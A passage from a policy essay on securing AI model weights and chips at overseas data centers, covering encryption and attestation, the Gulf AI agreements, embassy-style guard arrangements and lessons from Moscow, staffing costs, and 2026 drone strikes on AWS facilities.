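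Sabotage is also harder to detect during training. A company can check a deployed model for tampering by comparing it with the copy at home. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no clean copy to compare them with. Someone who altered the data or code could give the model a flaw that testers might miss.

A thief gains less from stealing a deployed model than an unreleased one, because anyone can already use the deployed model through the company's service. But the thief could run the stolen copy without paying, without the company's filters and without leaving records, and the company could no longer withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous. The thief's gains shrink as rivals catch up, so a company could keep each new model at home for its first six months or so and send it abroad later.

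The company should sort models by what they can do rather than by size. Smaller models are usually safe to send because a thief could often download a free model of similar ability. But a small model trained specifically to find software flaws could do more harm than a much larger chatbot.

Police protection does not keep customer data safe if the police themselves want it. Brookings notes that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws do not always fit US interests. A data-embassy law could help, but the surest protection is to hold less data. The site could delete conversations soon after answering them and serve only customers in the region. However, deleting these records would make it harder for the company to detect criminals and people trying to copy the model.

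A willing host can protect chips better than any other asset. It could still seize them or let them go missing, and some are easier to smuggle than others. Brookings notes that a thief could carry off standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100, while Cerebras' WSE-3, a chip about the size of a dinner plate, would be much harder to steal.

Chips placed abroad can be misused without being moved. Konstantin Pilz, then a researcher at the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, told the AI policy publication Transformer in late 2024 that Gulf states could rent American chips to Chinese customers over the internet, or train models themselves and send them to China. Guards at the site would not notice anything unusual. Preventing this requires control over who can open an account, so it matters who operates a site as well as who owns it.

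Spreading chips across more sites limits the damage from an attack on any one of them, but each site with a full copy of a model's weights gives thieves another chance to steal them. Suppose, for illustration, that a company divides its chips equally among ten countries and stores a copy of its weights in each. A bomb at one site would destroy only a tenth of the hardware. But if each copy had a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing the weights at least once that year would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. In practice, thefts by the same spy agency would hardly be independent.

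### Encrypting weights and keeping the keys in the United States

A company can use encryption to keep a model's weights in a building without trusting everyone who works there. It would encrypt the weights at home, send only the encrypted file abroad, and keep the key in the United States inside a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module.

To load the model, a server abroad would request the key. Its processor would send a signed report, known as an attestation, identifying the hardware and the software running on it. If the report matched an approved configuration, the American system would send the key over an encrypted connection. The server would then decrypt the weights into memory and start serving customers. The decrypted weights would be lost from memory when the server was powered off.

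This arrangement protects well against several threats. A burglar who steals a storage drive or a court that seizes the racks gets only unreadable files. The company has a record of each request for a key and can refuse the next one, so if soldiers took over the building, any server that restarted would stay locked. The emergency plan would have to include deleting the keys already on the site.

Encryption does not protect the weights while the model runs. A busy service may run for weeks without reloading, with readable weights in the memory of many machines. An administrator who controls the software on those machines could copy the weights.

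Confidential computing, a protection built into some newer chips, is meant to keep even a machine's administrator from reading the data being processed. Nvidia has offered a version on AI chips since the H100. But in October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail that showed its limits against attackers with physical access to the machine.

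The researchers built a device for less than $1,000 and placed it between a server's memory and its processor. By recording the encrypted traffic, they extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can forge a report that appears to come from a secure machine. The American system would approve the forged report and send the key for the weights to a machine the attacker controlled. The researchers also showed that forged reports could undermine Nvidia's protections for AI chips.

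Intel and AMD don't intend the technology to stop attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a data center in Virginia, where the company can choose who gets near the memory slots, but it is a serious gap in a foreign building where the landlord or host government might be the attacker. Cameras, escorts and tamper-evident seals would therefore have to protect the machines that keep the weights encrypted.

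The company also has to decide how long a key should last. If each key expires after a day, a host that seized the site could run the model for no more than a day, but a cut undersea cable would also shut down the service within a day. A month-long key would keep the service running during a cable break, but it would also let the host run the model for up to a month. A site with weak communications links may need a second connection to the company before the company can use short-lived keys there.

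A simpler defense is to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced such limits in May 2025 as part of stronger security for its newest model. Because weights are large and answers to customers are mostly short pieces of text, these limits can hinder theft of the weights without blocking most answers.

A model with a trillion weights (the numbers that define it), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A site that produces a million tokens (word fragments) per second sends out roughly four megabytes of text per second. A thief who hid the weights in that stream and increased its size by 5 percent would need about 58 days to copy the model, which gives the company time to notice if someone is checking. This limit doesn't stop a person who walks out with the weights on a drive. Anthropic said that its new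 measures did not aim to stop the most sophisticated attackers.

Encryption also can't stop a competitor from asking a model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers, wherever the weights are stored.

### RAND's security levels

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to breaking in through a supplier. They also described five security levels, according to the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand:

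- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 stops the ordinary operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5 stops those states when the theft is one of their top priorities.

RAND recommended keeping weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Building many sites abroad makes both harder.

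The levels mainly describe how skilled and well funded the attacker is. A host state might have mediocre hackers and still be a dangerous opponent because it controls the building's surroundings, licenses the guards and can pressure the staff's families. A site that would meet level 3 in Texas may not meet it abroad if the attacker is the host state. An owner should therefore ask for two ratings, one against outsiders and one against the host.

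### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

The largest test of these ideas is in the Persian Gulf. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States announced AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The agreements divide control differently.

The UAE and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42, an Emirati technology company with close ties to the ruling family, is to build it. The US Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centers and sell cloud services from them. The first project there, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 agreed to build and that OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate.

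According to the White House, the UAE promised to align its national security rules with those of the United States, including protections to keep American technology from reaching other countries. It also promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE would then have data centers on American soil, which would give Washington something close to the reciprocity that protects embassies.

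Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the country's main AI company. Humain buys chips from American companies and plans to run its own data centers, alongside projects with foreign partners. A US company that placed its model weights in a Humain-run data center would be relying on an operator owned by the host government, whereas in Abu Dhabi it would be relying on an American operator in a building owned by an Emirati company.

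American export licenses control chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The department does not publish the terms of individual licenses, so outsiders can't tell whether these requirements cover guards, inspections or the custody of model weights.

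In 2024, the Commerce Department opened its Validated End User program to data centers. As Transformer described it, approved foreign data centers could get chips more easily if they first met security standards. The US government might also require on-site reviews, regular reports and security commitments from the host government. G42 had already said it would cut ties with Chinese suppliers, apparently to reassure Washington.

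The United States briefly planned to control weights directly. A January 2025 Biden administration rule would have required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. For most countries, the rule would also have limited a US cloud company with general approval to placing at most 7 percent of its AI computing power in each country. The Trump administration said in May 2025, two days before the Abu Dhabi announcement, that it would rescind the rule. That left conditions on chips as the main way to influence what runs on them.

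Weights of deployed models were probably in the Gulf soon afterward, if not before. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It is less certain that frontier models are being trained there. In August 2026, Brookings was still writing about what the May 2025 agreements could do "if realized".

### The dispute over building abroad

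Opponents of building frontier sites abroad worry first about theft of model weights. The host government can compel anyone who builds, repairs or guards a site to cooperate, because they live under its laws. The FBI can get a warrant if it suspects a technician in Virginia, but in another country it has to ask the host government, which may be employing the technician as a spy. Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer that weights would be "significantly harder to adequately secure" abroad. Pilz agreed, partly because the United States has less intelligence capacity there to investigate a theft. Since the owner can never get stolen weights back, even a small increase in the risk could outweigh a large saving on electricity.

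The opponents' other main worry is that a host could gain leverage in a dispute by threatening to interrupt a data center, which is expensive and slow to replace. Brookings compares this danger with the world's reliance on advanced chip factories in Taiwan, though it doubts that AI computing will become as concentrated. It warns that the United States might take on new commitments to defend such sites. Host governments would also gain influence over safety rules, copyright and who can use the chips.

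Supporters of building abroad reply that the alternative may be to build less. Transformer cited the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, which expected AI data centers worldwide to need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while American generating capacity would probably grow by only 30 gigawatts. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the institute's analysis, thought that the United States could build only a few five-gigawatt data centers by then, even with government help. Gulf states can add power plants quickly, issue permits faster and pay for much of the construction. In the United States, several states are considering moratoriums on new data centers, and some counties already have them.

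The supporters also argue that refusing to sell would not keep AI out of the Gulf, because governments there could turn to China, and Washington would then have no say in how their data centers operated. If those governments buy American chips, Washington can attach conditions through export licenses. Fist compared the idea to "chips-for-peace", after the 1950s Atoms for Peace program, which shared nuclear technology with countries that accepted limits on its use. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a program to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to models.

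Both sides have a point about leverage, which shifts toward the host once a company depends on the site. The host's leverage depends mainly on the share of the company's computing there. Losing a site with 3 percent of a company's capacity is expensive but manageable, whereas a host whose site holds 40 percent can influence company decisions that have nothing to do with the site. A limit like the 7 percent in the abandoned rule would restrict this leverage more directly than any promise in a contract.

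The 130 gigawatts of power demand is worldwide and the 30 gigawatts of supply is American, so the difference is not the amount that American companies must build abroad. The figures also date from 2024. According to Brookings, the United States is one of the fastest countries in the world at connecting new sites to electricity, and developers there are building power plants next to data centers more quickly than in most other large economies. These plants still need gas turbines, which are in short supply.

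Even a severe US electricity shortage would not require companies to train frontier models abroad. They could move less sensitive work overseas and use the electricity this frees in the United States for training. Brookings points out that location matters much less for training than for inference, because answers reach users faster from a nearby site. Training can therefore stay in the United States without inconveniencing users, if there is enough electricity.

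Speed is a modest reason to run AI models abroad. Light in optical fiber takes at least 110 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to Virginia and back. People would notice that delay in a spoken conversation, but would hardly notice it in a written answer that takes ten seconds to produce. Local laws that require companies to keep data in the country may be a stronger reason to run models there.

Keeping partners on American technology mostly requires selling them chips and access to good models, not storing the newest weights in their country. The strongest objection to this compromise is that a government spending billions of dollars may refuse second-best models and demand the best one as a condition of the deal. Washington would then have to decide how much the partnership was worth.

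### Matching workloads to countries

Brookings asks which assets and workloads can go in which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. It says the risks depend on whether an American or a foreign company runs the site, what work the site does and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. This is more useful than asking whether to build abroad at all, since inference already runs around the world. The paper only sets out the questions, and Brookings plans to develop its framework over the following nine months. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the project, and Google itself plans to build abroad, including in Saudi Arabia.

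Under this framing, the two Gulf arrangements suit different models, and neither suits unreleased frontier models. An American-run hall in Abu Dhabi could reasonably hold deployed models some months after their release, with the keys kept in the United States and American staff in charge of the machines that decrypt the models. A company using a hall run by Humain should assume that Humain can eventually copy anything run there, so that hall would be suitable for smaller models and for chips that the company could tolerate losing.

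A close ally with a strong counterintelligence service, such as Britain, could host a deployed model from its first day. Whether such an ally should also host unreleased models is harder to decide. Its spies have less reason to steal from an American company, but its courts can still issue orders, and a third country's agents may find it easier to work there than in the United States. The owner would need a purpose that a site at home could not serve, which is the same test a US post must meet for its files.

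Someone other than the person who wants to use the model should apply that test. At an embassy, the political officer who wants the files has to persuade the regional security officer. In a company, the sales team will usually have a customer waiting, so someone outside that team should give written approval for each new model at each site. The approval should state the model, the reason for sending it and an expiry date.

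GAO's *Diplomatic Security* (2014), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the State Department did not systematically track the waivers and exceptions it had granted to its security standards for buildings. A company that places AI models or chips abroad should keep one list of all the exceptions it grants to its own security standards.

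## Dividing the guarding between host police, local contractors and Americans

No single group of guards can fully protect an overseas AI site. Host police have legal power in the street, but they answer to a government that may want the model weights. Local contract guards are cheap and know the area, but the same government can pressure them and their families. American guards are harder for the host to pressure, but they cost far more and, outside an embassy, have no more legal authority than any other foreign worker.

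Embassies assign guards according to what a dishonest one could expose. Host police and local guards protect the outside, where a dishonest guard could let in an attacker but could not read a classified cable. A few vetted Americans control the rooms where information can be read. According to GAO's *Diplomatic Security's Recent Growth Warrants Strategic Review* (2009), more than 1,200 Marine guards served in more than 130 detachments in 2009, or about nine per detachment.

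An AI site can follow the same principle, but its sensitive area may be much larger. An embassy keeps its secrets in a few rooms or on a few floors. At an inference site, every server running a model holds readable weights in its memory, so the sensitive area could include every server hall. The owner can shrink it by running the most capable model in one hall and smaller models in the others. Without that step, dividing the guarding as embassies do would only slightly reduce the number of Americans needed.

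### What to copy at each post

| Position | Who usually fills it at an embassy | Who should fill it at an AI site | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street and access road | Host police | Host police | A company has no power to disperse a crowd |
| Gates, fence and grounds | Local guards | Local guards | They look for weapons and intruders and never touch a server |
| Power, cooling and halls with smaller models | Local guards | Local guards | A theft or fire there costs money but exposes little |
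| Inner alarms and recordings | Marines, at many posts | Americans | Whoever runs them can silence an alarm or erase a recording |
| Door of the hall with the most capable model | Marines | Americans | Guards there must search people leaving as well as arriving |
| Escorts for repair crews in that hall | Marines or other cleared Americans | American technicians | An ordinary guard may not recognize a harmful device |

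Escorting is the hardest part of the embassy model to copy. A Marine watching a plumber in an embassy mostly needs to keep the plumber away from the safes, but someone watching a technician replace a server part has to know whether the new part belongs there. Companies should train some of their own data center engineers as escorts instead of hiring former soldiers.

Machines can take over some of the outer guarding. Data centers already use cameras, fences, vehicle barriers and doors that resist forced entry, and some patrol with drones or self-driving vehicles (Jones 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, Semafor). Someone could still bribe the firm that maintains the cameras' software, so the owner has to vet that firm as well.

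The housing arrangement for off-duty embassy guards is also worth copying. Under the State Department's 2001 agreement with the Marine Corps, Marines are to live within roughly 10 to 20 minutes of the embassy so that the whole detachment can return in an emergency. A company could house its American staff at a similar distance.

### Why embassy guards can carry guns

Article 37 of the Vienna Convention gives Marine guards immunity from prosecution as members of a mission's administrative and technical staff, unless they are citizens or permanent residents of the host country. Their immunity from civil suits covers only what they do on duty. Only the United States can waive these immunities.

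Immunity does not give guards the right to carry weapons, though it can affect whether the host can prosecute a guard who uses one. The Convention does not mention guns, and Article 41 requires everyone with immunity to respect local law. When Marines guard a US delegation at an international conference and host law or policy absolutely prohibits arming them, State Department rules say the regional security officer may, as an exception, post them without weapons. In practice, therefore, guns inside an embassy depend partly on the host's consent or tolerance.

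The host can also reduce the number of guards by limiting the size of the mission. In July 2017 Russia capped US embassy and consular staff at 455, which meant cutting 755 people, most of them local hires (Associated Press, 2017).

Company guards have no immunity. An American guard at a data center would need a work visa, a local guard license if the country issues them to foreigners, and a local weapons permit. The company would normally need a US export license to send the guns.

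The company would also struggle to vet its guards as thoroughly as the government vets Marines. The agreement with the Marine Corps requires at least an interim Top Secret clearance before a Marine goes abroad, and the final clearance normally follows within six months. The government grants clearances for its own work, so a company cannot request one for an employee who guards a commercial server hall. The company can run background checks, but it cannot search intelligence files.

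### Three ways to arm Americans inside the site

The US government could try to register the guards at a company's server hall abroad as members of its embassy. It could not simply lend Marines, because State Department rules keep them on US diplomatic property apart from narrow exceptions. Marines are also scarce. A new detachment normally needs a request 180 days ahead, and the Secretary of State decides within the Marine Corps' limits on people and money. The State Department inspector general's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2014) found limited progress in adding detachments at high-threat posts after Benghazi, so the server hall would be competing for Marines with embassies that had waited for years.

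Registering the company's own employees would be harder to defend. The Convention defines administrative and technical staff as people employed in the service of the mission, and guarding a private business is not the mission's work. A host that disputes someone's status may jail them, as Pakistan did in 2011. Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor, shot two men dead in Lahore and said he had acted in self-defense. Washington said he belonged to the embassy's administrative and technical staff, but Pakistan jailed him for nearly seven weeks, until the dead men's families accepted more than $2 million.

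Davis was at least working for the US government, so a host would have more reason to reject a claim of immunity for a company guard. Such a claim might also make the host suspicious of real embassy staff, and it would suggest that the data center was a US intelligence site.

American troops under a status-of-forces agreement would have clearer rules on weapons and jurisdiction than guards with mission status, but their presence would make a commercial data center look like a foreign base to local opponents and to enemies of the United States. The company would also lose some control, since soldiers take orders from their commander.

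The host could give special consent for a fixed number of named Americans to carry guns inside the innermost area, with immunity only for what they do there on duty. This option fits best because it doesn't involve the embassy or claim a military purpose. A host that badly wants the data center might accept it, but it would be granting a foreign company a privilege that it may deny its own citizens, and one bad shooting could end the arrangement.

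In Iraq, the US-led occupation imposed a much broader version of this privilege with an order exempting American contractors from Iraqi law. In September 2007, guards from the contractor Blackwater who were protecting US diplomats killed 17 Iraqis at Nisour Square in Baghdad. At Iraq's insistence, an agreement that took effect in January 2009 gave its courts jurisdiction over US contractors. American courts convicted four of the guards, but President Trump pardoned them in 2020, which would give another government reason to doubt a US promise to punish offenders at home.

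The United States would also have to consider what to allow in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could ask to post armed Emirati guards inside the data centers it finances in the United States. US federal law bars most people on temporary visas from possessing firearms, with exceptions for groups such as accredited foreign officials and some visiting police officers. Washington would have to exempt foreign company guards or explain why it was refusing them what American guards were allowed abroad.

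Few Americans would welcome foreign guards at a server farm in Texas, and their worry would have a precedent. In May 2017, while Turkey's president was visiting Washington, his security staff beat protesters outside the Turkish ambassador's residence. A grand jury indicted 15 Turkish security officials, but prosecutors later dropped the charges against most of them.

Reciprocity has shaped American decisions like this before. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on how to build new embassies in each other's capitals, the State Department accepted Soviet labor in Moscow. One of its internal reasons, according to the Republican congressman Henry Hyde (1990) in *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*, was that sending American workers would entitle the Soviets to bring their own to Washington. Using Soviet labor created a larger counterintelligence problem than the one it avoided.

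The Americans inside usually do not need guns, although all three routes assume they do. Their main job is to decide who enters the hall, search people leaving it and notice when a machine or a visitor behaves oddly. If gunmen arrive, the staff can lock the doors, call the police and cut power to the servers, which wipes the readable weights from memory. A few pistols would help little against a serious assault and not at all against the host's army. If a site is too dangerous for unarmed staff, it is better to keep the valuable model somewhere else.

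Where the owner trusts the host government but its police are slow to respond, it may be worth negotiating an exception so that armed guards can defend the inner door until the police arrive. Local guards with local permits may be able to do this from outside the hall, without any special status.

### What went wrong in Moscow

The US embassy in Moscow tested each part of this division of labor, because the host was a skilled and determined spy.

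The best-known failure began during construction of the U.S. embassy in Moscow. Under the 1972 terms, a Soviet contractor supplied the materials and did the site, foundation and structural work, while the Americans controlled the finishing of the top floors, according to U.S. Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy*. Soviet workers cast concrete columns and beams away from the site, where no American could watch. The contract allowed only nine American supervisors, and sometimes as few as five were present.

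A KGB defector, Victor Sheymov, said he had warned US officials in 1980 that the KGB planned to fill the building with listening devices. The Americans found some confirmation in 1982 but continued construction until August 1985. Hyde blamed the delay in stopping partly on the State Department's wish to avoid a diplomatic row and partly on the intelligence agencies' belief that they could find and remove any device. Hyde was a critic of the department and may have judged its motives harshly, but the embassy's own history confirms that officials doubted the building would ever be usable as intended.

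The Soviets took more care with their new embassy in Washington. *The Secrets of Mount Alto* (Kessler, 1987) reports that eight of them watched the construction and that nothing moved on the site without their approval. They found a device in a toilet partition. Their architect told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the Soviets X-rayed each piece of steel the night before workers put it up and refused any concrete cast off-site.

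The Americans eventually repaired their building by applying the inside-outside principle to its floors. Russia agreed in 1992 to let Americans build with American materials. A contractor with Top Secret clearance tore the eight-story building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four floors and a penthouse. The fifth floor became the transition to the controlled area above. The embassy could move in from May 2000, more than 20 years after the cornerstone was laid.

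The builders of a data center could divide the work similarly. Local companies can pour the foundations and build the offices. The owner should decide early which hall will house its most capable model, buy that hall's cabling, racks and locks from outside the host country, and have its own inspectors watch the installation. Servers are easier to protect than concrete because technicians can open and compare them, but inspecting a site with 100,000 chips takes a lot of work.

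American guards failed in Moscow too. Sergeant Clayton Lonetree was one of 23 Marines guarding the embassy, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Honeytrap That Ensnared One Marine in a Sexpionage Case* (2022), whose author had known him there. At the Marine Corps Ball in November 1985 he met Violetta Seina, an embassy telephone operator and translator who also worked for the KGB. They began a relationship, which Marines there were not supposed to do. According to *Caught in a Honeypot* (2014), from the US diplomatic oral-history association ADST, she introduced him to "Uncle Sasha", a KGB officer who recruited him. Lonetree's record was good enough that his superiors had picked him to help guard that year's summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

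He admitted giving the Soviets embassy blueprints and the names of American intelligence agents, according to Deseret News' *Marine to Leave Prison, but He Won't Shed Legacy*. A source told the Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet in U.S. Embassy Tied to Spying Case* (1987), that nobody knew about it until he came forward. In August 1987 a military court convicted him of espionage and 12 related charges. He served about nine years of a 30-year sentence.

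The Lonetree case shows that even Americans with clearances can be disloyal, and that local staff can reach them without having access to the files. The KGB only needed Seina to meet someone who worked near a safe. Hyde wrote that some American diplomats thought it safer to employ locals whom everyone assumed to be KGB than to bring in American support staff whom the KGB might secretly recruit. This argument has some force for a receptionist, whose access the embassy can limit, but it fails for the inner rooms, where even a known spy could read whatever lay open.

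The 2001 agreement between the State Department and the Marine Corps included several safeguards that a company could copy. Marines had to report their contacts with foreigners, and most spent only about 15 months at a mission. Those serving where the spying threat was critical could take a break in a safer country every six months. Junior Marines also had to stay single during the assignment, which a company could hardly require. These safeguards might not have stopped Lonetree, who broke an existing rule.

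A third Moscow case began with the 2017 staff cap. The cuts removed the embassy's local guards, so the State Department hired a Russian company, Elite Security, under a $2.8 million contract. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the no-bid contract also covered consulates in St. Petersburg, Yekaterinburg and Vladivostok, and the company had grown out of a business co-founded by Viktor Budanov, a retired general who had led Soviet counterintelligence. The Associated Press cited a Russian newspaper's report that Budanov had been Vladimir Putin's boss in East Germany and that Budanov's son now ran the company.

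The State Department replied that it had vetted the company and everyone associated with it. There was no public evidence that its guards spied on the embassy, and Marines and American agents still worked inside. Even so, Russia had forced the Americans to replace guards they employed with a firm whose founder had spent his career in Soviet intelligence. A host could do the same to a data center by canceling a guard company's license and leaving the owner only one other firm to hire. An owner should approve a second company before it needs one, and its security plan should work even if the host chooses the gate guards.

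### How far vetting can help

In 2014 the State Department's inspector general published an audit of how six embassies checked their local guards. The contractors had to run police, credit and residence checks and confirm previous employment with supervisors' recommendations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The obvious problem American embassies overlooked in security*. None of the six fully complied with the vetting requirements.

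The Foreign Service Journal (2014) reported that regional security officers at five of the six embassies often could not show that they had reviewed or approved the guards. It also described a guard who worked for months before anyone discovered his criminal history and several false identities. At another embassy, a contractor may have withheld as much as $1.48 million in guards' wages over three years. Guards cheated of their wages have a grievance and need money, which makes them easier for an adversary to recruit.

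Six embassies are too few to show how common such failures were. Spending more does not reliably prevent them. The guard contract for the embassy in Kabul could have cost $723 million over five years, yet auditors found that the contractor, Aegis, had not kept training and screening records for all its employees, according to *Audit Faults State Dept.'s Kabul Embassy Security Management* (2014) by POGO, a US watchdog group.

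Local privacy laws can also limit the vetting of guards. State Department OIG's *Audit of Contractor Compliance With and Department of State Oversight* recommended that the department consider these laws when writing contracts and adopt other checks where the usual ones were impossible. It also recommended better planning for the change from one guard contract to the next, so that new guards would not start before they were vetted. The department has since closed all 15 recommendations. An AI company would face the same privacy laws with less diplomatic help.

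Police background checks on local staff rely on the host government's records. Even a perfect check can reveal a thief whom the police have caught but not someone who works for the host's intelligence service, because the host would report a clean record. This limit matters more for protecting model weights than for preventing burglary. Checks protect the site from criminals and, to some extent, from third countries, but the owner has to limit what local staff can access to protect it from the host.

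The case of a Russian employee at the Moscow embassy shows why the limit on access has to come first. She worked for the Secret Service until 2017, when the State Department declined to extend her access after a routine security review. The Guardian reported that she had been able to see secret data for a decade. The U.S. Secret Service (2018) denied this, saying such employees did only work like translation, liaison and administrative support and never had access to classified information. Outsiders cannot check either account, but if the Secret Service was right, its access rules protected it throughout the years before the review raised a concern.

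Once on duty, local guards seem to do the routine work fairly well. State Department OIG's *Audit of Local Guard Force Contractors at Critical- and High-Threat Posts* (2016) observed guards at eight posts and found that they followed more than 90 percent of their security orders on average. The lapses included access control and mail screening, where mistakes can be serious. In a later audit of guards at the department's buildings in the United States, OIG also found lapses, including six failed access-control tests. The contract called for a $1,000 deduction for each failure, but nobody had made the deductions. Data center owners can run the same unannounced tests, but someone has to check the results before paying the contractor.

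### Staffing a 200-megawatt site

A hypothetical inference site that uses 200 megawatts of electricity can illustrate how many Americans this division of labor would need. Real projects are reaching this size. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi AI campus were due in the last quarter of 2026, according to Prensa Libre's *Medio Oriente mantiene su apuesta por los centros de datos*. All other figures for the hypothetical site are assumptions chosen to show the method.

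In this example, the site has about 100,000 chips, each needing two kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. The owner divides them equally among four halls and runs its most capable model in only one.

Filling one guard position day and night takes about five people. The position must be covered 168 hours a week. A guard with a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 hours a year, but 160 of those go to vacation, 80 to public holidays, 40 to illness and 40 to training. That leaves 1,760 hours on duty, or about 34 a week, and 168 divided by 34 is 4.9. If guards worked 48 hours a week with the same time off, about four would be enough, but they would be more tired and more likely to miss things.

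In the 2016 audit, one US mission had 1,046 guards for 312 guard posts (3.4 per post), and another had 674 for 236 (2.9 per post). Those ratios are lower partly because embassies don't staff every post around the clock. A guard commander, for example, might work only on weekdays.

Now count the positions at the invented site:

- **Outside the fence:** two police officers on the access road and two in a patrol car, for a total of four.
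- **Gates and grounds:** two guards each at the vehicle gate, the visitor entrance, the delivery entrance, the power yard and the screens for the fence cameras, four on patrol, one at each of the three halls with smaller models, and a supervisor, for a total of 18.
- **The hall with the most capable model:** two people at the door, two escorts, and two in the room that controls the inner alarms and recordings, for a total of six.

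The two escorts should be enough on most days. If 5 percent of the 25,000 chips in that hall need a repair each year, technicians would make between three and four visits a day.

The assumed annual cost is $300,000 for each American, including housing, travel and insurance, and $40,000 for each local guard. The local figure is higher than in the 2016 audit, where the contracts cost up to about $3,300 per guard at one mission and $21,900 at the other. The host pays its own police.

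| | Positions | Embassy mix | All American inside the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the fence | 4 | 20 host police | 20 host police |
| Gates and grounds | 18 | 90 local guards | 90 Americans |
| Hall with the most capable model | 6 | 30 Americans | 30 Americans |
| Total Americans | | 30 | 120 |
| Yearly cost, without police | | $12.6 million | $36 million |

The embassy mix saves $23.4 million a year, about 0.6 percent of the $4 billion that the chips alone would cost at $40,000 each. Cost is therefore a weak reason to hire locals at a site this large, though it would matter more at a small one. In a war zone, either force could cost many times more.

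The stronger reasons against an all-American force are legal and practical. The host would have to admit 120 foreign guards, and some countries reserve guard jobs for their own citizens. Ninety of the guards would check trucks and patrol the fence, and many of them could not speak to the drivers. If all 120 rotated every 15 months, as most Marines did, the company would have to hire and vet 96 new people a year, instead of 24 for a force with only 30 Americans. Each of them would know the site's routines and could be targeted for recruitment as a spy, as Lonetree was. An all-American force would remove the risk that local guards let attackers in, which might justify it where the owner has good reason to fear a raid with inside help. It would add little protection for the weights, because the same 30 Americans guard the hall in both versions.

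The result depends heavily on keeping the valuable model in one hall. If the owner ran it in all four, each hall would need its own pair of guards at the door and pair of escorts, though the halls could share an alarm room. That would require 18 American positions, filled by 90 Americans. Local guards would still fill the other 15 positions, and the yearly cost would rise to about $30 million.

The host may also limit the number of American guards by restricting visas. Ten Americans can fill only two positions around the clock, which is enough to guard the door but leaves nobody to escort technicians or watch the alarms. An owner who can get only ten visas should run its smaller models there and keep its most capable one out of the host country.

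## Planning for drone and missile attack

None of the guards in the 200-megawatt example could stop a drone. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which fired drones and missiles at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. By March 3, drones had damaged the US embassy in Riyadh and three Amazon data centers. Article 22 legally protected the embassy but not the data centers.

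### Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain

The drones hit data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, in the early hours of March 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). That day AWS said only that unidentified objects had struck a data center in the UAE and started a fire. Late on March 2 it said that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities, and that another had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it.

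The blasts caused only part of the damage. Water used to put out the fires ruined more equipment. The authorities cut the power, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore it.

AWS divides its cloud into regions, each with at least three "availability zones". The zones are separate groups of data centers within 100 kilometers (60 miles) of each other, so that if one fails the others can take over. Goel (2026) reported in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* that the drones hit two of the three UAE zones.

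Dividing computing among three zones protects well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once. Suppose each zone has a 1 percent chance a year of a long outage, independent of the others. The chance of losing at least two zones in the same year is then about 0.03 percent. Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance a year of a war in which each zone has an independent 50 percent chance of being hit. The possibility of war adds a 1 percent chance of losing at least two zones, over 30 times the risk from accidents. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why an owner needs its backup site outside the range of the same enemy.

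In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. More than 130 services were disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored only five in each.

AWS announced on September 15 that it could not recover any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Bahrain had lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many using backups. AWS said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

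Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, claimed on July 21 that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain. Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that nobody could independently verify the claim. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been offline for months.

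AWS had guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but WTOP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that companies design these to keep out intruders, not missiles. Backups in other countries helped far more. The UAE generally has strict rules about where domestic companies keep their data, but after the strikes it let some of them move data abroad. An owner should ask the host country for that permission before a war.

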